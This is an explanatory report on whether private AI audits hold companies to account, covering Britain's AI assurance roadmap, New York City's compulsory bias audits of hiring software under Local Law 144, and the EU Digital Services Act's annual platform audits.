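# Can private AI audits hold companies to account?

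## What AI assurance is, and Britain's plan to build a market for it

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system, or the organisation behind it, can be trusted. Banks, hospitals and employers rely on AI systems that they did not build and cannot readily inspect, and their borrowers, patients and job applicants know even less about them. Assurance providers offer to inform these groups by collecting evidence about the systems and reporting on it, much as financial auditors do with a company's accounts. Governments are interested in assurance partly because private firms can often hire expertise that regulators lack.

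An audit is a check against stated requirements, called the audit criteria. A company can audit itself. In a third-party audit, the auditor is an organisation that neither built nor uses the system, though the company being audited usually hires it. Certification is a formal statement that a product, process, person or organisation meets a standard. Accreditation is official confirmation that a body which audits or certifies others is competent and impartial. In Britain, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) grants it. A software company might hold a certificate from a firm accredited by UKAS. In most fields, however, firms can issue certificates without accreditation.

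### What an auditor can examine

*Auditing large language models* (2023), a University of Oxford paper by Mökander, Floridi and colleagues, distinguishes audits of governance, of the model and of the application. A governance audit checks who at the company developing a model is responsible for safety, how staff record risks and what must happen before a release. A model audit tests the model itself, for instance for how often it states falsehoods or how easily an attacker can get round its safeguards. An application audit examines a product built on the model, in the setting where people use it. If a bank turns a language model into an adviser for borrowers, the adviser could steer women toward worse loans even if the developer has excellent procedures and the model does well in general tests. The paper therefore proposes that auditors combine the three kinds of audit and pass findings between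 them.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then the British government's advisory body on data and AI, described a spectrum of assurance methods in *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021). The methods range from formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system satisfies some requirement, to impact assessments, which rely on judgement about harms that nobody has yet observed. Formal verification works only for properties that someone can define exactly, and CDEI noted that nobody can formally guarantee that a system's outputs are fair. Much of what the public wants to know about AI has to be assessed more by judgement than by proof.

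CDEI also borrowed a template from accountancy. An assurance engagement has three parties (the organisation responsible for the system, the practitioner who examines it and the user who relies on the result), together with a subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a conclusion. The template does not cover payment or what happens after the conclusion. Whether an audit can hold a company to account depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, what the audit measures, what access the auditor gets, and what follows from a bad result. An auditor who hopes for another contract from the client has a reason to be lenient. A harmful system can pass an audit that measures too narrowly. An auditor who sees only documents has to take the company's word for how the system behaves. If nobody publishes a bad finding and no rule requires the company to fix the problem, the company loses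 little more than the audit fee.

### Two British roadmaps

Britain has mostly left those four matters to buyers and sellers. CDEI's roadmap of December 2021 set six priorities: demand for assurance, support for the market, standards, a profession with specialised skills, regulation, and a role for independent researchers. The motive was partly economic. CDEI pointed to the British cyber security industry, which employed 43,000 full-time workers and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy in 2019, and expected AI assurance to become a significant industry too. It also distinguished trust, which is whether people rely on a system, from trustworthiness, which is whether the system deserves their reliance. Enthusiasts for the market have since tended to blur the two, though a growing assurance industry can increase trust without making systems more trustworthy.

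CDEI later became a unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which took over the project. In September 2025, DSIT published the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which named four barriers to the market: quality, skills, access to information, and innovation. The roadmap had no separate headings for regulation or independent researchers, two of CDEI's six priorities.

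The market estimates behind the plan come from DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024). It counted 524 companies supplying AI assurance goods and services in the UK in 2024, which employed about 12,600 people and generated £1.01 billion in gross value added, the value an industry adds to the economy. Only 84 of the companies specialised in assurance. Almost half of the 524 were AI developers (225) or "in-house adopters" (33), companies that use AI themselves. The remaining 182 were diversified firms. The UK government acknowledged in the roadmap that third-party firms are a relatively small portion of the market.

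The same roadmap also gives a much lower estimate of 161 "UK-based assurance firms", citing the same 2024 analysis. Neither this figure nor the 524 is a count of independent auditors. The wording suggests that 161 covers firms with a base in Britain, while 524 covers all firms that sell there, including foreign ones. But the roadmap does not explain how the two figures relate, and no combination of DSIT's four categories adds up to 161.

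In 2024 DSIT projected that the AI assurance market would reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at roughly the rate of the previous five years. A year later the government projected £18.8 billion, on the condition that barriers to widespread AI adoption come down. That would take growth of about 30 per cent a year for eleven years. The higher figure assumes that the policy succeeds, and it measures only the size of the industry, which could grow that large even if its audits found very little.

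### Why the department chose to certify people

Buyers in this market have trouble telling good assurance from bad. The UK government reported that certificates of competence in AI assurance already existed, but their quality was hard to judge and no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them. It also cited the World Privacy Forum, a research group, which found that as many as 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. DSIT considered three remedies.

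One option was to certify or register individuals who show they have the right skills, as professional bodies do elsewhere. Another was to certify processes, so that a firm could earn a quality mark for how it conducts a bias audit, for example. The third was for UKAS to accredit whole firms.

Certified processes would make audits more consistent, and because they rest on international standards, they could help British firms sell abroad. But certification is slow and expensive. Approval under the Common Criteria, a long-standing scheme for certifying the security of computer products, takes six months to a year on average, and the cost has deterred many firms. Assurance firms also tend to tailor their work to each client, and DSIT feared that certifying a method would suggest a consensus that did not exist and then keep the method fixed as practice changed. Accrediting firms posed a more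 basic problem, because accreditors need standards to assess them against. The relevant standards were few and narrow, while the services on sale ranged from staff training to software testing.

So the department chose to set standards for the people who do assurance work. It would convene a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, followed by a certification or registration scheme, perhaps for auditors first. The choice is defensible for a young field, since a competent auditor can adapt to a new kind of system faster than a fixed procedure can be updated. But DSIT conceded that the plan had a weakness, because a profession relies on courses and qualifications, and most AI auditing firms were still training their own staff.

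The largest gap in the plan is certification of AI products, which was "beyond the scope of this work". When researchers held focus groups with 35 members of the public for DSIT, participants judging a technology looked for shortcuts such as a familiar brand, word of mouth, or a certification mark. The plan would eventually give auditors a mark, but not products such as a hospital's diagnostic software or an employer's screening tool.

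The government's roadmap acknowledged that assurance providers have trouble getting the access they need. Depending on the service, they may need anything from a few documents to "white box" access to the system's inner workings. Clients hold back because they fear for trade secrets or do not know what an auditor needs. Part of the problem has technical solutions. The government's AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments for evaluating a model without exposing it. The roadmap itself committed only to mapping what auditors require, with guidelines for clients to come later, and until then clients decide what auditors can see.

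### What happened in 2026

The consortium began work in June 2026. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads it for an initial year, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. The founding members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and data policy. An advisory group under the trade association techUK represents industry. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists the products promised for the first year, including the code of ethics with a registration process, the skills framework, and a statement of what information auditors require. None of these appears to have been published by early December, about halfway through that year.

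The roadmap promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. In January the government announced a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, and NPL called the centre a cornerstone of the fund. DSIT's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), values the contract at £10.5 million before tax, over four years from April 2026. DSIT awarded it without a competition, on the ground that no other supplier could do the work. According to ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future*, the centre's funding is part of the £11 million, which would leave about £500,000 for everyone else. But the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), in a progress update published the same day as NPL's announcement, listed the fund and the centre separately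 and repeated the promise of a spring round. There is no sign that the round opened. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in its database of AI policies, still described the fund as active in July but mentioned no awards.

A new Prime Minister then succeeded Keir Starmer and abolished DSIT, as Penketh reported for BCS in *All change in government departments for the tech sector*. Its functions went to other departments. Kanishka Narayan, who had launched the consortium as a junior minister, became minister for AI with a seat at the cabinet table. The plan therefore has a supporter in office, but the new government has not publicly confirmed or cancelled it. Narayan's written statement to Parliament on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), set out the government's approach without mentioning the roadmap, the consortium or the fund. It emphasised the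 state's own capacity to test AI. In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan recalled that Parliament's early laws on child labour achieved little until 1833, when the state appointed four factory inspectors.

The AI Security Institute, whose staff test the most advanced models before release, received £240 million in the 2025 spending review, more than twenty times the assurance fund. But the institute covers only the most capable systems, leaving ordinary AI products to the private market. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, so even its work on the most capable systems depends on their goodwill.

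### What a standard can certify

Companies most often cite ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that two international standards bodies published in 2023. It certifies a management system, meaning the policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews through which an organisation handles AI. A certified company has shown an auditor that it runs such a system, but not that any particular product is accurate or fair, so certification counts as a governance audit in the Oxford scheme. UKAS has been piloting accreditation for the firms that issue these certificates. *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*, from the chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, describes a 2025 standard that sets rules for those firms' skills and independence. The European Union's AI Act does regulate products, but most providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or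 lending, assess their own compliance. Outside assessors, known as notified bodies, are required mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products such as medical devices, where EU law already required them. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its high-risk duties were to begin in August 2026. EU legislators have since postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

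Singapore's government built its own testing toolkit, AI Verify, which it released in 2022 and later made open source. The toolkit combines technical tests with a checklist of processes, and companies can run it on their own systems without hiring anyone. In February 2025, the foundation that now looks after the toolkit began a pilot that pairs private assurance firms with companies deploying generative AI, so Singapore's assurance market is growing around a public tool.

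### Audit-washing and the case for compulsion

Goodman and Trehu warned in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022) that companies could use weak or narrow audits to look accountable without changing anything that matters. This could happen even with an honest auditor. If a law or a customer requires "an audit" without specifying who conducts it, what it covers and what standard applies, the company can choose an audit it expects to pass. Once it passes, customers and regulators may stop looking for problems, which leaves them worse off than if they had known that nobody had checked.

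Britain's market has some of the conditions for this. DSIT found that most buyers seek assurance to limit risks to their reputation, and a favourable report serves that aim best. But the same concern can make a company want to find faults before journalists do. Outsiders can't easily tell which effect is stronger, because companies that choose to be audited don't have to publish the findings.

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the large technology companies, objected more broadly in *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023) that audits can displace firmer rules. It argued that they turn political questions into technical ones and leave the industry with the power to define the problem. For example, auditors of software said to read job applicants' emotions might find equal error rates for men and women without ever considering whether employers should use such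 software at all.

Defenders reply that rules and checks need each other. CDEI argued that standards for AI are not enough without trustworthy information about whether organisations follow them, and even a ban needs somebody to detect breaches. DSIT added that assurance can deal with risks "in the here and now", while regulation is still taking shape. Both replies are sound, but neither answers AI Now's political point that a government with an assurance market to show may feel less pressure to legislate. The British record gives that point some support. In 2024 DSIT was still saying the government intended to place binding requirements on the developers of the most powerful systems, and two years later the AI Security Institute still works by invitation. But nothing shows that the assurance plan caused the delay. Worry about growth and relations with American companies would explain it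 equally well.

Other critics want stronger audits, backed by law. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations involved in algorithmic auditing, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten. They recommended that the law require owners of AI systems to undergo independent audits against clear standards and to disclose the key findings, and that governments consider accrediting auditors. In *AI auditing* (2024), Birhane, Steed and colleagues reviewed audits by academics, journalists, regulators and others and found that only some led to accountability.

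One that did was *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit nobody had commissioned. It tested commercial software that identified a person's sex from a photograph, and named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ as making far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test and found that all three companies had released new versions, with error rates for darker-skinned women between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points lower. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, had error rates of 31 and 22.5 per cent for the same group. With so few companies, the comparison cannot prove that publicity caused the improvement, but it is good evidence that an auditor whom the company neither chose nor paid can get results. Outsiders could do this audit because anyone could send photographs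 to the products and count the mistakes. They have no such access to a bank's credit model, or to the hiring software that New York City now requires employers to have audited.

Britain's plan would do most to improve auditors' competence. In *Going pro?* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute examined how far professionalisation can work without regulation, and it has since joined the consortium. Lara Groves, a senior researcher there, said in the BCS announcement that the institute's research had found that a professional assurance sector would help companies demonstrate trustworthiness. A code of ethics would also give auditors a stronger basis for refusing to remove findings that a client dislikes, but it would not give them a right to see the model or oblige the client to act on the findings. A voluntary register would have less control over its members than older professions have. An AI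 auditor who left the register could go on selling audits to any willing client, whereas a dentist who loses registration has to stop practising.

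## New York City's compulsory audits of hiring software

New York City was the first jurisdiction to make private bias audits of commercial AI systems compulsory. The city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. The law forbids employers to use certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Unlike British companies, which decide for themselves whether to buy assurance, New York employers must have any software the law covers audited, though they still choose and pay the auditor. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and enforces them.

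### What the law requires

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for jobs in the city, or employees for promotion. Such a tool uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation, and it must "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under DCWP's rules, a tool meets that test only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Whether a tool is covered therefore depends largely on how the employer describes its own procedures. Two companies could use the same program to score CVs and only one would need an audit, because the other gives the score no more weight than other factors. Software vendors have no duties under the law.

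Each year the auditor calculates how often the tool selects applicants of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The audit does not cover age or disability. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates that it will use the tool, what the tool assesses and how to ask for an alternative process, though it need not provide one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it.

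Violations carry fines of $500 to $1,500 a day. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) calculates that a single continuous violation at the higher rate would come to $547,500 a year, but the law does not specify whether each tool, applicant or job advertisement counts as a separate violation. Employers can be fined for failing to audit, publish or notify, but not for an audit's results. An employer whose software selects Black applicants at half the rate of white applicants can publish that figure and keep using the software without violating Local Law 144. The law's supporters expected publicity to help candidates avoid such employers and give employers a reason to demand fairer tools.

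### The impact ratio, and what pooling does to it

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most-selected group. If employer A advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 30 per cent divided by 50 per cent, or 0.6. If employer B advances 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, the ratio is 1.0.

Most people who read these audits look for a ratio of at least 0.8. That threshold comes from federal guidance, which generally treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". A lower ratio can prompt an investigation but does not prove that the employer broke the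 law, and Local Law 144 does not mention the rule.

Employer A's ratio is well below the threshold. But if the auditor pools the two employers' data, 100 of 200 men (50 per cent) and 80 of 200 women (40 per cent) advance. The ratio is then exactly 0.8, and A's disparity no longer shows.

The city allows this in some cases, and DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) gives examples. According to the law firm Armstrong Teasdale's *NYC Publishes Final Rule on Use of Automated Employment Decision Tools*, an employer must normally use data from its own past use of the tool, but it can rely on an audit of other employers' data if it also gave the auditor its own data or has never used the tool. Employer A could therefore publish the pooled 0.8 if its own 200 applicants were in the pool.

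The same problem appears in real hiring data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications that employers had screened with software from pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants by how they play online games. Across all 156 employers, the software recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, and no racial group's ratio fell below 0.8. Taken separately, 10.6 per cent of the positions with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. The applications came from several countries and date from before the law took effect, so they are not evidence of breaches in New York, but they show that an average across employers can hide adverse impact in individual positions. Pymetrics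 supplied the data under an agreement that gave it no power to edit or veto the research. In an earlier study, which pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and confirmed that the company trained them to avoid adverse impact.

For tools that score applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but employers set their own cut-offs. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1.0, even if the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants and all of them are men.

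### The firms that sell the audits

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditors. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced 20 per cent of the reports, and BABL AI produced 16 per cent. Holistic AI and BABL AI specialise in AI, as do Eticas and ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. Eticas built software to automate the tests that the law requires. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, drew on that work to describe the limitations of the city's framework, including problems with data reliability and the range of groups that the audits cover. ForHumanity, a non-profit, writes audit criteria and certifies people as competent to apply them.

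Fixed criteria are meant to make audits comparable. If every auditor applies the same test, readers can compare employers' results, and a client gains less by shopping around for a lenient auditor. Local Law 144 partly achieves this by prescribing the calculation, and auditors have praised it for that. But auditors have interpreted even this short formula differently. Gerchick and colleagues found that 54 per cent of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the rate of the most-selected group.

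A common formula also does little good if the data are poor. The rules let auditors use "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and some audits relied on scores from a random-number generator. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even where it lacked data on the race or sex of most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone.

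The law defines independence loosely: an auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the tool, but can take a fee from the employer. ForHumanity has a stricter definition, modelled on financial auditing, that separates auditing from advice. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the American research organisation Data & Society, found that practice in New York varied widely. Some firms that prepared clients for audits refused to call themselves auditors, because they thought an auditor should never give advice. Others sold both services, and one interviewee argued that working closely with clients had improved the clients' data and therefore the audit. Two interviewees said that advisory work paid better than the audits. A firm that hopes to sell such work risks losing more than its audit fee if it upsets the client. Some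 employers had another of their own departments do the audit and counted that as independent.

### What the auditors said

For the same study, the researchers invited 42 people and interviewed 17 between July 2023 and January 2024, most of them auditors or providers of related services. They complained most often about access to data. The law requires employers to get the audit, but the vendor often holds the data and has no obligation to share it. One interviewee described having to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor", and others said non-disclosure agreements hindered access. Many employers had never recorded their applicants' race or sex, and some had concluded that they therefore could not be biased. Auditors sometimes guessed these details from applicants' names, which the rules prohibit. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women because about half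 of Americans are. Another interviewee said the guidance on choosing data was so loose that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick rows that "would give stellar results".

Interviewees were almost as critical of the definitions. Several blamed lobbying by vendors and large employers for the law's narrow scope. One said the phrase "substantially assist" created "huge loopholes", since a company can always point to a person who makes the final click. Some clients decided they were exempt, and others waited to see whether DCWP would fine anyone.

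Some clients commissioned an audit and then did not publish it. An interviewee who had worked with a vendor said that "everybody is scared" of publishing a ratio below 0.8, because it could be grounds for a lawsuit. An employer with a bad result therefore had to choose between giving evidence to people who might sue and risking a fine that DCWP might never impose.

A few interviewees said the audits had helped by prompting clients to document their systems properly for the first time, or to adopt wider ethical practices. Groves and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Auditors' complaints should be treated with some caution because they stand to gain from stricter audit laws. But their stories of guessed races and invented sex ratios are more believable because they reflect badly on their own trade.

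*Auditing Work* recommended that future laws hold developers as well as employers responsible and make audits lead to action; define their terms and metrics clearly; set standards for auditors and oversee them; and guarantee access to data. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code & conduct* (2024), a companion paper for policymakers, expanded these four recommendations to six and called for serious penalties and a public register of audits. It also suggested barring vendors from selling a tool until it met a specified standard, whereas New York's audits have no pass mark.

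### Why a missing audit proves little

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each, about as long as a determined job-seeker might spend. The search and a follow-up survey found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. Even among the 267 employers that had vacancies in the city at the time, the researchers found just 14 audits and 12 notices.

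These numbers suggest mass disobedience but do not prove it. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such software, or might have decided that its own falls outside the definition. It might not know about the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might have put the report somewhere obscure, sent its notices by email, or kept a completed audit to itself. Only some of these would be breaches, and an outsider can't tell which explanation applies. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, so the law can change an employer's behaviour without producing an audit.

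The published results are hard to interpret for the same reason. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. This could be because employers were withholding bad audits, or because most of the tools were fairly even-handed. In the larger collection that Gerchick and colleagues assembled a year later, 53 per cent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to count. The later finding shows that employers sometimes publish unfavourable results. But 83 per cent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the applicants with missing details far outnumbered the rest, so the true ratios could be quite different.

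### The Comptroller's audit of the enforcer

DCWP has relied on complaints to enforce the law, although job-seekers rarely know what software an employer has used on them or how much weight it carried. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged the enforcement "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the main findings. Of the test calls about hiring software that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline, 75 per cent never reached DCWP. The agency had found one case of non-compliance in 32 companies' published audits, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. DCWP had neither used its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's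 technology office.

The law's vagueness can't explain that difference, because both teams reviewed the same published documents. Better checking would have caught more problems under the existing rules.

DCWP agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. The interviews and demonstrations could matter most, because they would let the agency test an employer's claim to be exempt. DLA Piper told employers in January 2026 that they might face more investigations and higher penalties, and Timko and Schmidt, writing for DCI Consulting in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, gave similar advice. Both firms have a commercial interest in these forecasts, since DLA Piper advises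 employers on compliance and DCI Consulting is one of the two busiest auditors under the law.

Stricter enforcement would produce more audits but would not by itself make them more informative. Bommasani and colleagues noted in their 2026 paper that the city's guidance still did not distinguish ratios for a single position from ratios for pooled data. The federal rules that make a low ratio risky have also become less certain. In 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that questioned the legal theory behind adverse-impact claims, and its effect on employment law remains unclear. If federal agencies stop pursuing such claims, an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 will face less legal risk, though rejected applicants could still sue and the city's Commission on Human Rights could still act under local discrimination law.

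## Europe's compulsory audits of large online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives auditors a legal right to data, which auditors in New York often struggled to get from software vendors. The Act's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and Google Search. Under Article 37, they must hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check whether they comply with the Act. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, lets most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves.

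The audits bear on AI because these services rely on recommender systems, the machine-learning software that decides which posts, videos or products each user sees. The audits will also have to cover the chatbot ChatGPT, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, added to the list as a very large search engine in August 2026, as Peers notes in *Digital Services Act* (2026). It was added too late for the 2026 round of audits.

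### What Article 37 requires

The platform chooses and pays the auditor, within limits that *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) describes. The auditor must not accept a fee that depends on the result, stay for more than ten consecutive years, or have sold the platform other services in the previous twelve months. The platform must give the auditor access to its data, computer systems, testing environments, staff and premises, and must not interfere with the choice of samples.

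For each obligation in the Act, the auditor reaches a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion must explain why, and the result is a disclaimer of opinion. The platform publishes the report, though it may remove sensitive details. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the platform has a month to respond in writing to the auditor's recommendations. It can reject a recommendation, but it must justify doing so and propose another way to comply.

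A negative audit carries no penalty in itself. The Commission enforces the Act against the largest services and can investigate them, accept binding commitments from them or fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover. It bases those decisions on its own findings.

### Why nearly every platform failed

The Dutch branch of KPMG, an accountancy firm that itself audits platforms, compared the audit results in *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). In the first round, in 2024, 18 of 19 services, all except Wikipedia, received a negative conclusion on at least one obligation. KPMG's chart shows negative overall opinions for only 16 of the 19 (84 per cent). KPMG does not explain the difference, but auditors sometimes decline to give an overall opinion. In 2025, 19 of the 23 published reports were negative overall. Stripchat received a positive opinion,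 Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. Temu and XNXX were also required to publish reports but had not done so by December 2025.

These failure rates mostly reflect the rule that one negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. In 2025, 79 per cent of auditors' conclusions on individual obligations were positive, 15 per cent were positive with comments and only 6 per cent were negative, down from 11 per cent a year earlier. The counts also depend on how shortfalls are labelled. Zornetta's table of the 2024 results lists outright non-compliance at only eight services and classes many other shortfalls as "partly compliant".

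In 2025, platforms most often failed in their duty to promptly tell people who had reported illegal content what the platform had decided and how to challenge the decision. Auditors gave negative conclusions on this duty in 43 per cent of reports. Access to internal data helped auditors find some failures. In 2024, for example, Deloitte applied the fashion retailer Zalando's own methods to the company's internal records and got different figures from those Zalando had published.

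Auditors were much gentler about systemic risk, the part of the Act most relevant to algorithms. Article 34 requires the largest services to assess the risks that their design and use create, including risks to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reviewed all 19 reports from 2024 and found that most conclusions on these articles were positive or positive with comments. Four services received disclaimers, and only X, formerly Twitter, received negative conclusions. Auditors remained fairly lenient in 2025. According to KPMG's figures, 73 per cent of conclusions on the main duty to reduce risks were positive or positive with comments, 9 per cent were negative and 17 per cent were undecided.

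The auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks and had matched each risk to a countermeasure. The Act also requires a new assessment before a platform launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to carry one out. As Albert points out, they did not say whether any particular feature should have had one, which would have required them to decide what counts as a critical impact.

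A platform can follow a careful procedure and still leave out an important risk. In its 2026 risk assessment, X acknowledged that AI had made fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but mainly discussed images made elsewhere. At the time, the Commission was investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, had generated sexually explicit images of people without their consent. An auditor who checks only that X assessed and scored each risk on its list would not notice the omission.

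That assessment comes from the third round of reports, which *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) described on 1 December. Some reports had still not appeared, and there is no overall count of the results yet. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that checks would threaten adults' privacy and drive people to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting children for the second year running. An auditor can therefore fault a client two years in a row, but the client can carry on as before until the Commission intervenes.

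### How the accountancy firms worked

Three accountancy firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. FTI, a consultancy, audited X, and Holistic AI, one of the busiest auditors in New York, audited Wikipedia. The accountancy firms used methods from financial auditing, such as inspecting records, interviewing managers and watching staff carry out procedures.

The auditors also left much of the interpretation of the law to their clients. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY's audit of Facebook copied the text of the Act as its audit criteria and added management's own definitions where there were any. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. For instance, the Act tells platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook took this to mean at least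 seven violations in a year, after which it would block the user for 24 hours. An auditor who accepts that definition can check whether Facebook follows its own rule, but not whether the rule satisfies the Act.

Publishing such definitions at least lets outsiders criticise them. In the Commission's consultation on the audit rules, major accountancy firms warned that leaving auditors to define the criteria would make results harder to compare and could undermine auditors' independence. The Commission chose flexible rules anyway, partly so that good practice could develop. Holznagel argues that auditors must still interpret the law themselves, because Article 37 requires them to assess compliance with the Act rather than with a platform's reading of it.

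Audits of advertising to children show how much the choice of criteria matters. The Act forbids platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the 2024 audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. At Facebook and Instagram, EY accepted users' stated age as the test of reasonable certainty, so a 13-year-old who claimed to be 18 counted as an adult. At YouTube, EY reported that the service distinguished minors from adults with reasonable accuracy, but gave no error rate and did not explain how it had checked.

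KPMG was more candid about TikTok's recommender system, reporting that it could not get enough evidence to determine whether users' choices had properly altered the recommendations throughout the audit period. Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok received worse conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while other platforms received favourable ones on evidence that seemed no stronger. The researchers saw only the public reports, and the confidential versions may contain better evidence. If they do not, auditors have been basing favourable conclusions on evidence that nobody examined closely.

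The researchers also propose testing the algorithms from outside. An auditor could create simulated accounts for teenagers and adults, give them similar interests, and compare the advertisements they receive. This would test what the system does, including when users lie about their age, and the auditor could repeat the comparison as the system changes.

Most of the first audits did not attempt this. In its report on YouTube, EY declined to give any opinion or assurance about how the service's algorithms were designed, operated or monitored. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their audits of TikTok and LinkedIn. EY explained that algorithms may not work consistently as intended and can reproduce their programmers' biases. Holznagel replied that these are reasons to test an algorithm. By 2025, no auditor had given a negative conclusion under the Act's articles specifically on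 recommender systems. But those articles require platforms to explain the main factors behind recommendations and to offer a version without profiling, which a platform can do even if its default feed harms users.

### Disclaimers where the Commission was investigating

The accountancy firms also gave no conclusion on many of the obligations that the Commission was already investigating. EY gave none on 14 provisions at Facebook, including the main duties on systemic risk and the protection of children. It said the Commission might hold "potentially significant contrary evidence" that EY had not seen. The European Contact Group, a coalition of large accountancy firms, had recommended this approach. Albert suspects another motive, since an auditor that clears a platform shortly before the Commission finds it in breach could face legal claims or damage to its reputation.

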